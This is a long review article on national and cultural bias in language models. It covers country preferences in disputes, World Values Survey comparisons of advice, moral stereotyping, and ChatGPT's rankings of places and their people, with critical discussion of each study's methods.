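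The researchers also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should pick China for the first question and its opponent for the second. A model that names the same country both times is probably reacting to the wording or to the order of the options. The main analysis kept only the 31 scenarios in which the answer switched countries in at least 70% of model-language combinations. The effects were in the same direction under a looser cut-off that kept 75 scenarios.

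These are the scores for China in English, averaged over its seven opponents:

| Chinese-made model | Base model | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen's base model was close to neutral. Its assistant ended at +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 that it would side with China. The abstract calls this an 18-fold shift, but the odds rose about 21-fold from the base model to reach 18 to 1. All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04, and finished at −0.96 for Llama, −1.01 for Gemma and −2.77 for Mistral.

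Qwen's preference was strongest against Japan (+4.39) and the United States (+4.34) and weakest against Indonesia (+0.78). It was as strong in routine disputes over airspace or trade as in politically charged ones. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible cut the score on the first question from +3.09 to +1.37, which still means odds of nearly 4 to 1. Bladon and Bent also tested invented countries. Qwen ranked "Zhaodong", a name chosen to sound Chinese, highest and "Bretherland" lowest, while Mistral ranked Bretherland highest. Memorised facts about real countries can't explain that result.

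### How much the experiment settles

The evidence for a general rule is much weaker than the evidence for Qwen. Six of the seven developers' models moved in the expected direction, but seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 12.5% of the time. A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives a lower figure, about 3%. Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China. The Western models only had to move against China to count as moving in the expected direction, whether or not they favoured their own country, and Mistral scored France at −1.46 in English.

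Mistral's score for France rose by 1.91 to +0.45 in French, which Bladon and Bent present as their clearest example of language bringing out a home preference. The example is weak because Mistral was often likely to begin its reply with something other than "A" or "B". Those two answers together got only 9% of the probability in English, compared with 60% in French, so the English score rests on a small share of the model's likely replies. Bladon and Bent also state that no other assistant favoured France in any language, but their table shows positive scores in French for five others, including +0.57 for Gemma. The study included no other French model to compare with Mistral.

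Prompts in Chinese shifted five of the seven assistants towards favouring China. But the base models shifted in the same direction, by amounts that were not statistically distinguishable from the assistants' shifts. Claude had translated all the scenarios, and its wording may have affected the comparison.

The results also depended on how the question was asked. When Bladon and Bent let the assistants write a sentence or two of reasoning first, Qwen picked China and its opponents about equally often. It tended to choose whichever country was option B and then justify that choice. Its probabilities still leaned towards China, but by +0.84, or about 2.3 to 1. Someone who asked Qwen for a short explanation would therefore have seen much less of the preference than the headline figure suggests.

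A neutral score from a base model is also hard to interpret. Base models have had no training in answering questions, so the score may mean that the model has no preference or that this test fails to draw one out. Most of the base models did answer "A" or "B", but that doesn't prove that the dispute affected their answers. Mistral's base model gave the two answers a combined probability of 0.04%, which makes its score almost meaningless. Bladon and Bent concede that base models may have hidden leanings. All the models tested are also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), and commercial chatbots are far larger.

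If post-training did create Qwen's preference, the experiment does not show whether anyone intended it. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, and companies would normally do part of that work in post-training. But the scenarios left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, and censorship does not require a chatbot to take China's side in a dispute over an imaginary aircraft. The preference may be a side effect of training on politically careful answers. To find out, researchers would need copies of a model saved at each step of post-training, which most companies don't release.

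### Countries that score badly on every task

Other evidence points back to the training data. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) asked 16 models to classify sentences about countries, changing only the country's name. One sentence described a country whose ambitious policy plan collapsed when partners asked to verify its funding. The correct label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria, so any change in a model's answer must come from the name. The four tasks were judging a country's credibility, the seriousness of a breach of international law, the urgency of a humanitarian crisis, and the tone of a news sentence. Each task used about 1,000 sentences and 228 countries and territories, in English, Russian and Chinese.

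A score above zero means that a name drew more favourable labels than the average country's name. Sweden scored highest at +0.62, followed by Denmark. North Korea scored −1.26, the Gaza Strip −1.01, Syria −0.91 and Venezuela −0.53. North Korea, Syria and Venezuela scored poorly on all four tasks, but most countries' scores depended more on the task. Israel averaged +0.15 on three tasks but −0.43 on the one about breaches of international law, where the United States, Britain, China and Russia also scored poorly.

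The model errs by applying a government's bad reputation, which its conduct may well deserve, to a sentence that already contains the answer. If an aid agency used such a model to sort reports by urgency, the country's name could change a report's ranking. The models also made more errors about North Korea, with accuracy on the credibility task 0.16 below average on a scale from 0 to 1.

Elbouanani and colleagues found the same pattern of favoured and disfavoured countries in base models as in assistants. They report that post-training weakens it slightly, though the effect is negligible by their own standard. Asking in another language didn't correct the pattern either. Scores for China were lower in Chinese than in English, although nine of the sixteen models came from Alibaba, including the Qwen assistant that Bladon and Bent had tested.

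These results are compatible with Bladon and Bent's, because the tests measure different things. A country's general reputation can come from millions of news articles and survive post-training largely intact. Choosing a winner between two governments is closer to giving advice, which models learn to do in post-training. Some of the audit's prompts also gave the base models worked examples, which may have made their leanings easier to detect. On present evidence, "not the data" is too strong as a general conclusion. Waight and colleagues show that training text can tilt a model towards a government, although Qwen's results show that a strong preference can also appear between the base model and the assistant.

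### Whether the developer's country matters

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares how models describe political figures and finds that answers vary with the region a model comes from. It also explains that the cause is hard to isolate because a developer's location influences its training data, the languages it supports and the rules it must follow all at once.

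A larger and more recent test found no such home advantage. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, counted how often 24 models, half American and half Chinese, refused to help people gain power or take it from others. The requests ranged from workplace rivalries to diplomacy, and none specified illegal methods. The researchers stated the user's country in the model's instructions and gave the other party a nationality, then swapped the two and asked again. Both groups of models leaned the same way, although the researchers had expected American models to protect Americans and Chinese models to protect Chinese people.

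That common leaning was against the United States when it stood to lose power. When someone asked for help reducing another party's power without gaining any, the odds of a refusal were 17% lower when the target was on the American side than when it was on the Chinese side. Models also helped others take power from Americans more often than they helped Americans take it from others. When nobody would lose anything, they slightly favoured American users. These effects are small, as refusal rates on the two sides never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points. Swapping two neutral countries produced no bias beyond chance.

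The tasks are too different for this to refute Bladon and Bent. Their models had to pick a winner, so even a mild preference showed up in the probabilities. In *PowerBench* a preference showed up only if it was strong enough to turn help into a refusal. A model could usually side with China in disputes and still help an American outmanoeuvre a Chinese competitor. The parties in *PowerBench* were also mostly people and groups with a nationality, whereas Bladon and Bent used governments in a dispute. *PowerBench* tested 24 finished assistants, with no base models for comparison, so it can't show what post-training did to any of them.

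An average over twelve models can also hide an unusual one. Bladon and Bent's Chinese models would have looked fairly neutral as a group without Qwen. Martorell and colleagues found a similar effect with language in a separate set of requests. Each model refused noticeably more often in some languages than in others, but those languages varied from model to model, so the differences nearly cancelled out in the average.

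### When the judge cannot see the names

Most people encounter a chatbot's opinion in several paragraphs of prose, which forced choices and refusals leave out. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) had seven models write legal analyses of invented atrocities, then write them again with the attacker and victim swapped. In one scenario, Russian forces bomb an apartment building and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians, and in the swapped version Ukrainian forces do the same to Russians. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two analyses and scored how unequally they treated the countries, from 0 to 15, based on features such as loaded wording and the assignment of blame.

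All seven models treated countries in conflict less evenly than fictional or friendly ones, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. The raw scores overstate the unevenness because two long answers always differ somewhat. Swapping the countries in the prompt produced a score of 3.78, but rewording only the opening line produced 2.54.

Alibaba's newer Qwen 3.5 models stood out here too, scoring 1.63 and 2.43 points higher for disputes involving China than for other disputes. No other model's score rose by more than 0.55. The scores measure unequal treatment in either direction, so they don't show that the models favoured China. The two models also sometimes rejected the story for only one of the two countries, for example by objecting that the events had never happened. The larger model did this in 14% of the pairs involving countries in conflict or tension, and the smaller one in 22%. Even if the objection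 is accurate, supporters of one country receive it in place of the legal analysis given to supporters of the other.

Abboud and colleagues also used Claude to score which country came off better. Claude, like other models, has learned the countries' reputations, so some of the bias it found might have been its own. To check, they replaced the names with "Country X" and "Country Y", removed capitals, leaders and other clues, and had Claude score a sample of the answers again. The table shows how often the first country came off better, excluding cases that Claude scored as showing no difference.

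| Country favoured | Names visible | Names hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Israel over Iran | 87% | 64% |
| South Korea over North Korea | 84% | 65% |
| Ukraine over Russia | 82% | 72% |
| United States over China | 79% | 54% |
| Kosovo over Serbia | 73% | 70% |
| Israel over Palestine | 69% | 36% |

The preference for the United States over China almost disappeared, and the one for Israel over Palestine reversed. Kosovo's advantage over Serbia barely changed. The overall scores fell by only a quarter of a point out of 15. When Claude named a favoured country for the same pair of answers both with and without the names, it chose the same one 92% of the time.

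Each percentage rests on about 30 comparisons, so moderate changes could be due to chance. Hiding the names may have removed information that a fair judge would need, such as whether a phrase is loaded when applied to a particular country. Abboud and colleagues could not separate this effect from bias in the judge. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence that chatbots treat warring countries unequally than of which countries benefit.

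## Advice on family and work, compared with local values

Chatbots' answers favor one side in private disputes as well as international ones. If a woman writes that her husband wants her to give up her job, a chatbot may reply that her career matters or that a marriage needs compromise, and either reply favors one way of living. To learn whose values the advice reflects, researchers need a record of what people in each country believe, and most use the World Values Survey.

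### What the survey records

The World Values Survey began in 1981 and has covered 120 countries in seven rounds, according to King's College London's *Trust in trouble?* (2023). The latest round ran from 2017 to 2022. Most respondents spoke to an interviewer face to face, though those in Japan answered online or by post. Each national team must translate the English questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population. The topics include how important religion is in a person's life, whether men make better business executives than women, and whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents.

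Every question has a fixed set of answers, so researchers can easily put it to a chatbot. The simplest comparison is between averages, but averages can mislead. Suppose that half of a country strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees. The average is "neither agree nor disagree", and a model that always gave that answer would match the country perfectly while expressing a view that nobody there holds. Some researchers therefore compare the share of people who chose each answer, using a measure called the Wasserstein distance:

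distance = average number of steps each answer must move to turn one set into the other ÷ (number of options − 1)

In the example, each respondent would have to move two of the four steps on a five-option scale, so the distance is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. The distance is 0 for identical sets of answers and 1 for sets at opposite ends of the scale.

The result also depends on what researchers ask the model to do. They may ask for its own answer, tell it to answer as a 60-year-old Pole, or ask it to guess what most Poles would say. A model could guess correctly and still give Poles advice that few of them would endorse.

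### The people a model most resembles

The best-known early comparison is *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023). The Harvard researchers objected to the common claim that language models perform like "humans", because people in different societies answer psychological tests differently. They sampled 1,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT to each of the survey's questions and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations.

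Across the 262 variables left after data cleaning, GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were farthest from those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Atari and colleagues then correlated GPT's answers with each country's average answers, and compared the result with an existing measure of the country's cultural distance from the United States. The more a population differed from Americans, the less GPT's answers tended to resemble theirs, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 countries with data.

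The pattern also appeared beyond opinions, in a test where people choose which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo is used on hair. People in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies tend to pair things by category. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

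GPT's answers were closest to those of Americans, but not very close to those of any population. On two of the main dimensions along which the answers varied, GPT was an outlier from every population. Atari and colleagues think the training text is the most likely cause of the Western lean, though they did not test this. They also suspect that companies' later efforts to make chatbots inoffensive contribute to it. Answers to survey questions also don't show what a chatbot will tell someone with a family problem.

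### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

In an April 2026 audit, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata wrote ten personal dilemmas and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on them. In one, a family is arranging the user's marriage to someone the user feels nothing for. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad but ageing parents who need support. Others concern an unhappy marriage, a degree chosen by the parents, a manager's bad decision and a doctor who dismisses a patient's doubts.

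The supposed users came from ten countries. For the United States, the assistants received each dilemma in English with no country named. For the other nine countries, they received three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The assistants gave 840 answers in total. The prompts were in nine languages, not the seven stated in the abstract.

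One of the dilemmas comes from a woman who married six months ago. Her husband and both families expect her to leave a career she worked hard to build, and she does not want to. In the Indian version, Google Translate turns this into Hindi and the assistant writes its advice. Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, then read the advice, along with a note that the person is from India. Each gives it a score from 1, for strongly collectivist, to 5, for strongly individualist. Jeripity Venkata averages the two scores and compares the result with a figure from the World Values Survey, converted to the same scale:

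gap = score of the advice − survey figure for the country

In the paper's illustration, the advice scores 3.9 and the survey figure for Indian views on women's careers is 2.08. If both numbers measure what they are meant to, the assistant is 1.82 points more individualist than Indians are.

The average gap over all 840 answers was +0.76. It was similar for GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) and smaller for Gemini (+0.46). The dilemmas about women's careers and arranged marriage produced the largest gaps, +1.85 and +1.78. The gap on challenging a manager was −0.26, because the assistants tended to advise caution. The paper highlights Nigeria (+1.85), India (+0.82) and Japan (−0.43), the only country with a negative gap. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the assistants push Western values on most of the world and rely on an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded.

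### Survey questions that do not fit the dilemmas

These gaps do not measure what the audit was designed to measure, because the paper's question numbers do not match its descriptions of the questions. The question numbers below are from the World Values Survey questionnaire.

| Question | Topic according to the audit | What the question asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government |
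| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in one's life |

Only the last one fits. The World Values Survey (2024) data file for the United States uses the same numbering for Q71 and Q45, so a different version of the questionnaire is unlikely to explain the mismatch. The audit's figures also suit the real questions better than the labels. On "divorce", Americans come out more traditional than Indians (2.10 against 2.39), which is hard to believe. On "authority", China is at the deferential end and Mexico at the other, which would be an odd ranking for obedience to parents but is plausible for confidence in government.

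The audit therefore seems to have compared advice about a woman's career with her country's confidence in universities, and advice about leaving ageing parents with views on female executives. It did not use Q38, the survey's question about the duty to care for parents. GPT-4o had checked which of the five topics suited each dilemma, but that check would not reveal that the topics were linked to the wrong survey questions.

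The conversion to a five-point scale looks faulty too. Several countries have a figure of exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which Jeripity Venkata explains by saying that their averages fall at the very end of the answer scale. That would require every respondent in the country to have chosen the same extreme answer. The calculation more probably stretched the scale so that the lowest country got 1 and the highest got 5. In that case a 5 marks the most extreme country on that question, which may not be strongly individualist, and subtracting that figure from a judge's score makes little sense. The worked example also wrongly uses 2.08 as India's figure for the question on women's careers. The paper lists that figure as 1.00, and 2.08 is the average of India's five figures.

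The advice scores are more informative because they don't depend on the survey. The table shows each country's average score across the versions of the prompt, alongside the gaps calculated from the paper's published figures.

| Country | Average score of the advice | Gap from the survey figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nigeria | 3.91 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 3.96 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.65 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | +0.9 |
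| India | 3.04 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 4.22 | +0.7 |
| United States | 4.23 | +0.6 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 3.68 | −0.4 |

Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India, although the paper states that India's is the second-largest. The assistants adapted their advice most for India, to a score almost exactly in the middle of the scale. Advice for Japanese users scored about the same as advice for Mexican and Chinese users, on the individualist side of the middle. Japan's gap is negative because its survey figures are so high. For four of the ten dilemmas the figure is 5.00, the maximum, so no advice could have produced a positive gap on those dilemmas.

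The results support a narrower finding, that outside India these assistants gave advice that two other models rated as fairly individualist, with modest differences between countries. But the judge models may share the assistants' leanings. They also had access to the user's country, which could have affected their scores, as country names affected Claude's when it judged legal analyses of atrocities. The two judges' scores correlated only moderately (0.58), and no person from any of the ten countries checked them. One independent researcher ran the study, using ten dilemmas and machine translation.

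The dilemmas may also have tilted the result. Jeripity Venkata calls them balanced, but most of the users in them make clear what they want. The student hates the degree, and the wife doesn't want to give up her career. A chatbot that encourages people to do what they already want would score as individualist in every country, whatever it had learned about Western values.

### Guessing how moral other people are

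A model can also misjudge a society when someone asks about it directly. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They asked GPT models how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewards according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. They then compared the models' guesses with a large survey of people in the same countries.

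The models tended to overestimate how much people value care and underestimate how much they value purity. They also overestimated overall moral concern in some Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in other countries, including Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. A researcher who used such a model instead of interviews would conclude that Nigerians care less about right and wrong than they report, and that Americans care more.

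*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the published version draws on 90,802 respondents and 103,680 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Participants and models rated each moral statement from 1 to 5. For each country, the researchers combined the gaps between the models' estimates and people's own ratings on the six values into a single distance. This distance was largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Models from Meta and Google went through similar tests. A second comparison, which used a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries, produced the same pattern.

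Atari, a co-author of the study, told Dolan that people misjudge the morals of other groups too, so the models may have learned a human prejudice from what people write. Part of the gap may also arise because people in some countries agree more readily with survey statements of every kind. A model that doesn't reproduce that habit will seem to underrate their morals even if it is otherwise accurate about them. The respondents also took the survey online, so they were probably better educated and better connected than their compatriots. Neither point easily explains why the models overrated Americans, but both make the size of the error uncertain. The GPT models are also old, and newer ones may be more accurate.

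### Speaking the language without sharing the values

Zewail and colleagues tested whether chatbots pick up local values along with the local language, which they learn from texts that local people wrote. The test included 4,666 new participants in nine countries where English is not the main language. When the researchers asked the models in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, the models still underrated the moral concern of non-Western populations.

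*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) examined whether models get closer to local values as they get better at a language. The researchers chose Danish and Dutch because each is spoken mainly in one country, and added English and Portuguese. A prompt might ask the model, in Danish, to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down their replies. The researchers then compared the share of imaginary people in favour with the share in the real survey.

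Google's Gemma models came closer to local values as their language skills improved. OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, did so only in English, and in Dutch the better models matched local values less well. Five of the six models were closer to American values than to Dutch ones when they wrote in Dutch. The same was true of three models in Danish and none in Portuguese. Much of this could be noise, because the models often contradicted themselves when the researchers reworded a question. A model's consistency predicted its fit with local values better than its language skills did.

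In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how justifiable various acts are, from 1 to 10, in the languages that interviewers had used in each country. Its answers differed considerably between languages, but they matched local views best in English-speaking and Western European countries. On divorce, abortion and homosexuality, they clustered around typical Western positions. On dodging fares, cheating on taxes and taking bribes, the model was stricter than people almost everywhere. That strictness doesn't reflect any nation's views and may result from training chatbots to be well behaved.

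The advice audit also provides some evidence that does not rely on its survey figures. When the user's country was stated in both languages, Claude's advice was slightly more collectivist in the local language than in English (by 0.14 points), while Gemini's was more individualist by the same amount. GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference. These shifts are small, and their opposite directions suggest that using a language does not in itself make a chatbot's advice reflect the values of that language's speakers.

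### Naming the culture or retraining the model

The easiest remedy is to tell the model where the user comes from. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an earlier study by Tao and colleagues in which this brought the answers of later GPT models closer to local values for 71% to 81% of countries. These figures count any improvement, however small. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) tested ten models on 63 survey questions in 11 languages. Naming the culture helped more than switching to its language, and doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English.

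The models still leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Japan's inclusion is another reason to doubt the audit's claim that assistants misread the Japanese as unusually group-minded, and it makes "Western" a slightly inaccurate name for the lean.

In the advice audit, adding the user's country to a prompt in the local language lowered the average individualism score from 3.94 to 3.74. The drop was larger for Mexico (4.05 to 3.52) and China (3.95 to 3.50), but advice for Brazilians became more individualist (4.10 to 4.27). This approach also relies on users stating their nationality, and Rystrøm and colleagues point out that few people do.

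Developers can instead train a model further on survey answers, which is called fine-tuning. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this on small models from the United States, Poland and China in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). They described 63 types of people by country, sex, age and education, asked each model to answer as those people would, and measured the Wasserstein distance between its answers and those of real respondents. No model did best on its home country. Alibaba's Qwen 3 did worst on Chinese respondents, with a distance of 0.436, so its answers were off by more than two-fifths of the scale on average.

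They then fine-tuned on the five types that a model had matched worst, using fewer than 1,200 examples and less than 15 minutes on a single graphics chip. In Bielik, the Polish model, this reduced the mismatch by 16.8%, and the match improved for all five types. But the errors shifted to other groups. The people Bielik matched worst were all American before the training and all elderly Chinese afterward.

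The results of the two remedies are not directly comparable, since one is a count of countries and the other a measure of distance. Fine-tuning started from prompts that already stated the person's country, so its 16.8% improvement was in addition to any improvement from naming the country. Fine-tuning is also more durable, because it does not rely on the user. However, a developer who wanted to serve every group would have to keep checking that helping one had not harmed another, and the experiment covered only three countries. Both remedies improve a model's answers to survey questions, but it is unclear whether they improve its advice, particularly because post-training can create national preferences that a survey of family values would not detect.

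### Whose standard should the advice follow?

Researchers disagree about whether a model should match the people of a country, as both remedies assume. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, argue for aligning models to local values. They found that Western models put autonomy first, while Chinese models favoured harmony. They warn that a single standard may lead people to mistake cultural differences for "moral or behavioral deficits".

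The eldest child in the audit is an example of this. An adviser who sees caring for parents mainly as a burden will say that relatives who expect it are applying pressure, although in many societies they are asking for ordinary decency. Advice also has different consequences in different places. Someone who refuses an arranged marriage may lose a home or an income that depends on the family, and a chatbot trained on American self-help books may not ask about that risk.

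A common standard can also leave out something that matters to users in the country where the model was made. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, asked 27 models 150 questions about matters such as grief, marriage and addiction. The models mentioned religion less often than Americans expected in a survey of 1,125 people, especially for practical troubles. The researchers had picked the 150 questions with the biggest mismatch from a pool of 343, so the result exaggerates the overall difference. Their argument that "secularism is not necessarily neutrality" doesn't depend on the size of the difference, since a chatbot that suggests a therapist but never a priest or an imam still favors secular help.

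The case for a common standard starts with people who disagree with their neighbours. In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia checked five models' survey answers for closeness to Western values and for conflicts with human rights principles. The second check matters because a model that accurately reflects a population can also endorse discrimination that most of its people support. In one of the audit's dilemmas, a user has had severe anxiety for almost a year. A doctor recommends a therapist, but the family says that treatment would bring shame. If most people in the country agreed with the family, a chatbot that followed the majority would advise the user against therapy.

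National averages are also a poor guide to an individual user's values. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite research in which characteristics such as gender, age and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks. Someone who asks a chatbot about a family quarrel may well be the one who disagrees with the family. Following local values also requires the model to estimate them, and Zewail and colleagues found that these estimates were least accurate for some of the regions that local alignment is supposed to help. A user in Morocco could then receive a stereotype of Moroccan values instead of an American view.

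A chatbot can resolve part of the dispute by using what it knows about a place to explain the likely consequences of each option, then leaving the decision to the user. But the audit's judges would score leaving the decision to the individual as individualist, and a parent who believes that marriage is a matter for the whole family would agree.

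## ChatGPT's rankings of places and their people

People also ask chatbots to compare populations, for example by asking which of two countries has smarter people. In their audit *The silicon gaze*, Kerche and colleagues put such questions to ChatGPT and required it to choose one of the options. The title adapts "male gaze", a feminist term for the way films show women as men like to see them. The researchers argue that a chatbot similarly presents places from the viewpoint of the mostly Western people who built it and wrote its training text.

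Between March and May 2025, researchers put 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. A typical question was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" Each question came with an instruction to pick one place and reply with only its name. The 311 comparisons included matters of taste, such as "better vibes", and open insults, such as "smellier people". The places were 197 countries, the states of the US and Brazil, 170 British and American cities, and 162 neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro.

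### From pairs to rankings

Each of the 197 countries was paired with each of the other 196. "Germany or Brazil" and "Brazil or Germany" counted as separate questions, so one comparison took 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions. The 311 comparisons took about 12 million questions for the countries alone.

The researchers asked in both orders because early tests had shown that, for some questions, the model always named whichever country came first. A country that the model chose both times gained a point, and the other country lost one. If the answer changed with the order, neither score changed. In an example with three countries, the model prefers A to B and B to C in both orders, but its answers for A and C are split:

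| Pair | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | +1 | −1 | |
| B and C | | +1 | −1 |
| A and C | 0 | | 0 |
| Total | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The ranking is therefore A, B, C. With 197 countries, a score can run from +196 to −196.

### Smart countries, artistic countries and good bread

ChatGPT placed every high-income country in the top group for "smarter" people, along with several emerging economies such as China and India. It placed most African countries in the bottom group and ranked Chad last. Tunisia and South Africa were the only African countries above the middle.

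ChatGPT ranked France first for both "more artsy" people and "better bread". Much of Africa and the Arabian Peninsula ranked low on both, although Egypt, Nigeria and Ethiopia were exceptions on art. China ranked only in the middle for art, despite its thousands of years of painting and literature. Brunei and the Marshall Islands, which have very small populations, came last on these lists.

The same pattern appeared inside countries. In Brazil, the model rated people in São Paulo, the Federal District and Minas Gerais the smartest, and people in the northern states of Amazonas and Maranhão far less smart. The northern states are poorer, and most of their people are mixed-race, black or indigenous. In London, New York and Rio, the neighbourhoods it rated as having "more beautiful" people tended to be whiter or richer.

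Eastern Eye's *ChatGPT labels UK's poorer areas as 'most racist' and 'stupid'* reports that ChatGPT ranked Bradford among the three worst places for racism, stupidity and laziness. Graham, one of the researchers, said the outputs were "without doubt, stacked against places that are poorer" and have larger ethnic minority populations. But Blackpool and Wigan, the other two places ranked worst for laziness, are overwhelmingly white, so poverty fits that list better than ethnicity. The audit includes no statistical test that could separate the two.

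### Which comparisons the model avoided

About 16% of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal. Some refusals were outright, such as "Neither" or an apology. Others were odder, such as "Japan" when the model was asked whether Australia or South Korea had better sushi.

Ties and refusals were most common for insults about individuals, such as stupidity, ugliness, laziness, stinginess and "sluttiness". They were rarest for traits of a society, including safety, work–life balance, corruption and political stability. Kerche and colleagues had no access to OpenAI's training records, but they suspect that post-training caused the difference, because human raters usually mark down rude answers. The researchers' count combines refusals with answers that changed with the order of the names, so a high figure for "stupid" could mean that the model often declined, or that it often named the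 first country on the list.

If the researchers are right about the cause, the training filtered harsh words more than harsh judgements. The model compared countries on who was "smarter" with less resistance than on who was "stupid", yet ranking last for "smarter" is as insulting as ranking first for "stupid". The filtering was also incomplete, since the researchers could still rank neighbourhoods by who was "more ugly", "more ignorant" or "smellier", and the pattern matched the one for beauty. Calling a country corrupt or unsafe can also harm its people, for instance when they apply for a visa or look for investors, but such claims are common in newspapers and raters have little reason to object to them.

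### Five kinds of bias

Kerche and colleagues sort the causes of these rankings into five types.

| Type | How it works | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Availability | Places with plenty of easily collected text, mostly English, do better | Brunei and the Marshall Islands finish last for art and bread |
| Pattern | The model repeats common pairings of words | Phrases like "smart Finns" lift rich countries for "smarter" |
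| Averaging | The model reduces many sources to one familiar theme | Iran comes first for poetry, thanks to Rumi and Hafez |
| Trope | A stereotype fills in for missing evidence | North Korea is the "stingiest" country |
| Proxy | Something countable replaces something that is hard to measure | The "happier" US states are those with higher incomes and longer lives |

The types are useful for thinking about a ranking, but the audit doesn't show that they caused any of these results. The researchers devised them by reading the rankings and maps, and describe the work as interpretation. They could not see the training text, so they could not count how often "smart" appears near "Finns". The explanations can also fit opposite outcomes. A shortage of text explains both why Brunei came last for art and why Iran came first for poetry, since a single famous theme dominates the little text the model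 was trained on. Someone could test the idea on a model with published training data by counting word pairings, then checking whether they predict its rankings.

Some of ChatGPT's rankings do not fit the consistent preference for richer, Western regions described in the university's press release, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (Kerche and Graham, 2026). Iran led on poetry and Costa Rica on "vibes", while Brazil and Nigeria both ranked high for music. The model seems to have ranked poorer countries higher for culture and charm than for intelligence, which is itself an old stereotype.

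### Facts and reputations

Some rankings follow real differences between countries. An earlier paper, *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024), measured how accurately models reproduce such differences before prompting them for opinions. For each of 2,000 inhabited places around the world, it gave the model the coordinates, the address and a list of nearby places. The model rated the place from 0.0 to 9.9 on a topic.

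On measurable topics such as temperature, population density and infant mortality, the ratings often put places in nearly the right order. The best rank correlation with real data was 0.89. However, the models tended to rank places in Africa and India too low for population density.

Manvi and colleagues then asked the models to rate the residents' likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. The ratings correlated with infant survival, by up to 0.70 for intelligence. Infant survival is a good measure of poverty and health care, but it doesn't measure whether people are moral or attractive. The models had apparently rated people's character based on information about their living conditions.

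To compare models, the researchers calculated a bias score:

bias score = correlation with infant survival × average spread of the ratings × (share of questions answered)²

A model scores zero if it gives every place the same rating, rates places at random or refuses to answer. Scores averaged over the five traits ranged from 0.09 for Meta's Llama 2 and 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo to 0.54 for Google's Gemini Pro.

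GPT-4 Turbo's low score was partly a result of using only the ratings a user would see. The researchers had access to the probability the model assigned to each possible rating, so they also calculated a weighted average. This revealed leanings too small to change the visible rating. The table shows the correlation with infant survival under both methods.

| Trait of residents | Most likely rating | Average of possible ratings |
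| --- | --- | --- |
| Likability | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Attractiveness | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Morality | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Work ethic | 0.47 | 0.66 |

Some of these leanings appeared only in the second decimal place or beyond, but a forced choice could still turn them into wins and losses. Kerche and colleagues' rankings may therefore show the direction of the model's preferences correctly but make them look much stronger than they are.

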